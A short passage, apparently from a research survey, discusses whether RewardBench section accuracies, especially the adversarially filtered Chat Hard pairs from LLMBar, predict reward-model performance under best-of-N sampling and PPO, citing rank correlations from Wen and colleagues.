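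There is even less evidence on adversarial filtering. Wen and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for each section of RewardBench. Chat Hard consists mostly of LLMBar pairs, many of which were kept after adversarial filtering with ChatGPT. Accuracy on Chat Hard predicted results on ordinary chat prompts better than accuracy on the Chat section did, with rank correlations of 0.68 against 0.53 for best-of-N sampling and 0.50 against 0.35 for PPO. The margins of error are large, between 0.06 and 0.11. Accuracy on the Safety section predicted chat results about as well as Chat Hard did (0.66 and 0.61), although its pairs didn't go through that filter. The Chat pairs may have been too easy to reveal differences between the reward models. Comparing how well LLMBar's candidate pairs predict results before and after filtering, on the same policies, would show whether the filter itself improves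 prediction.
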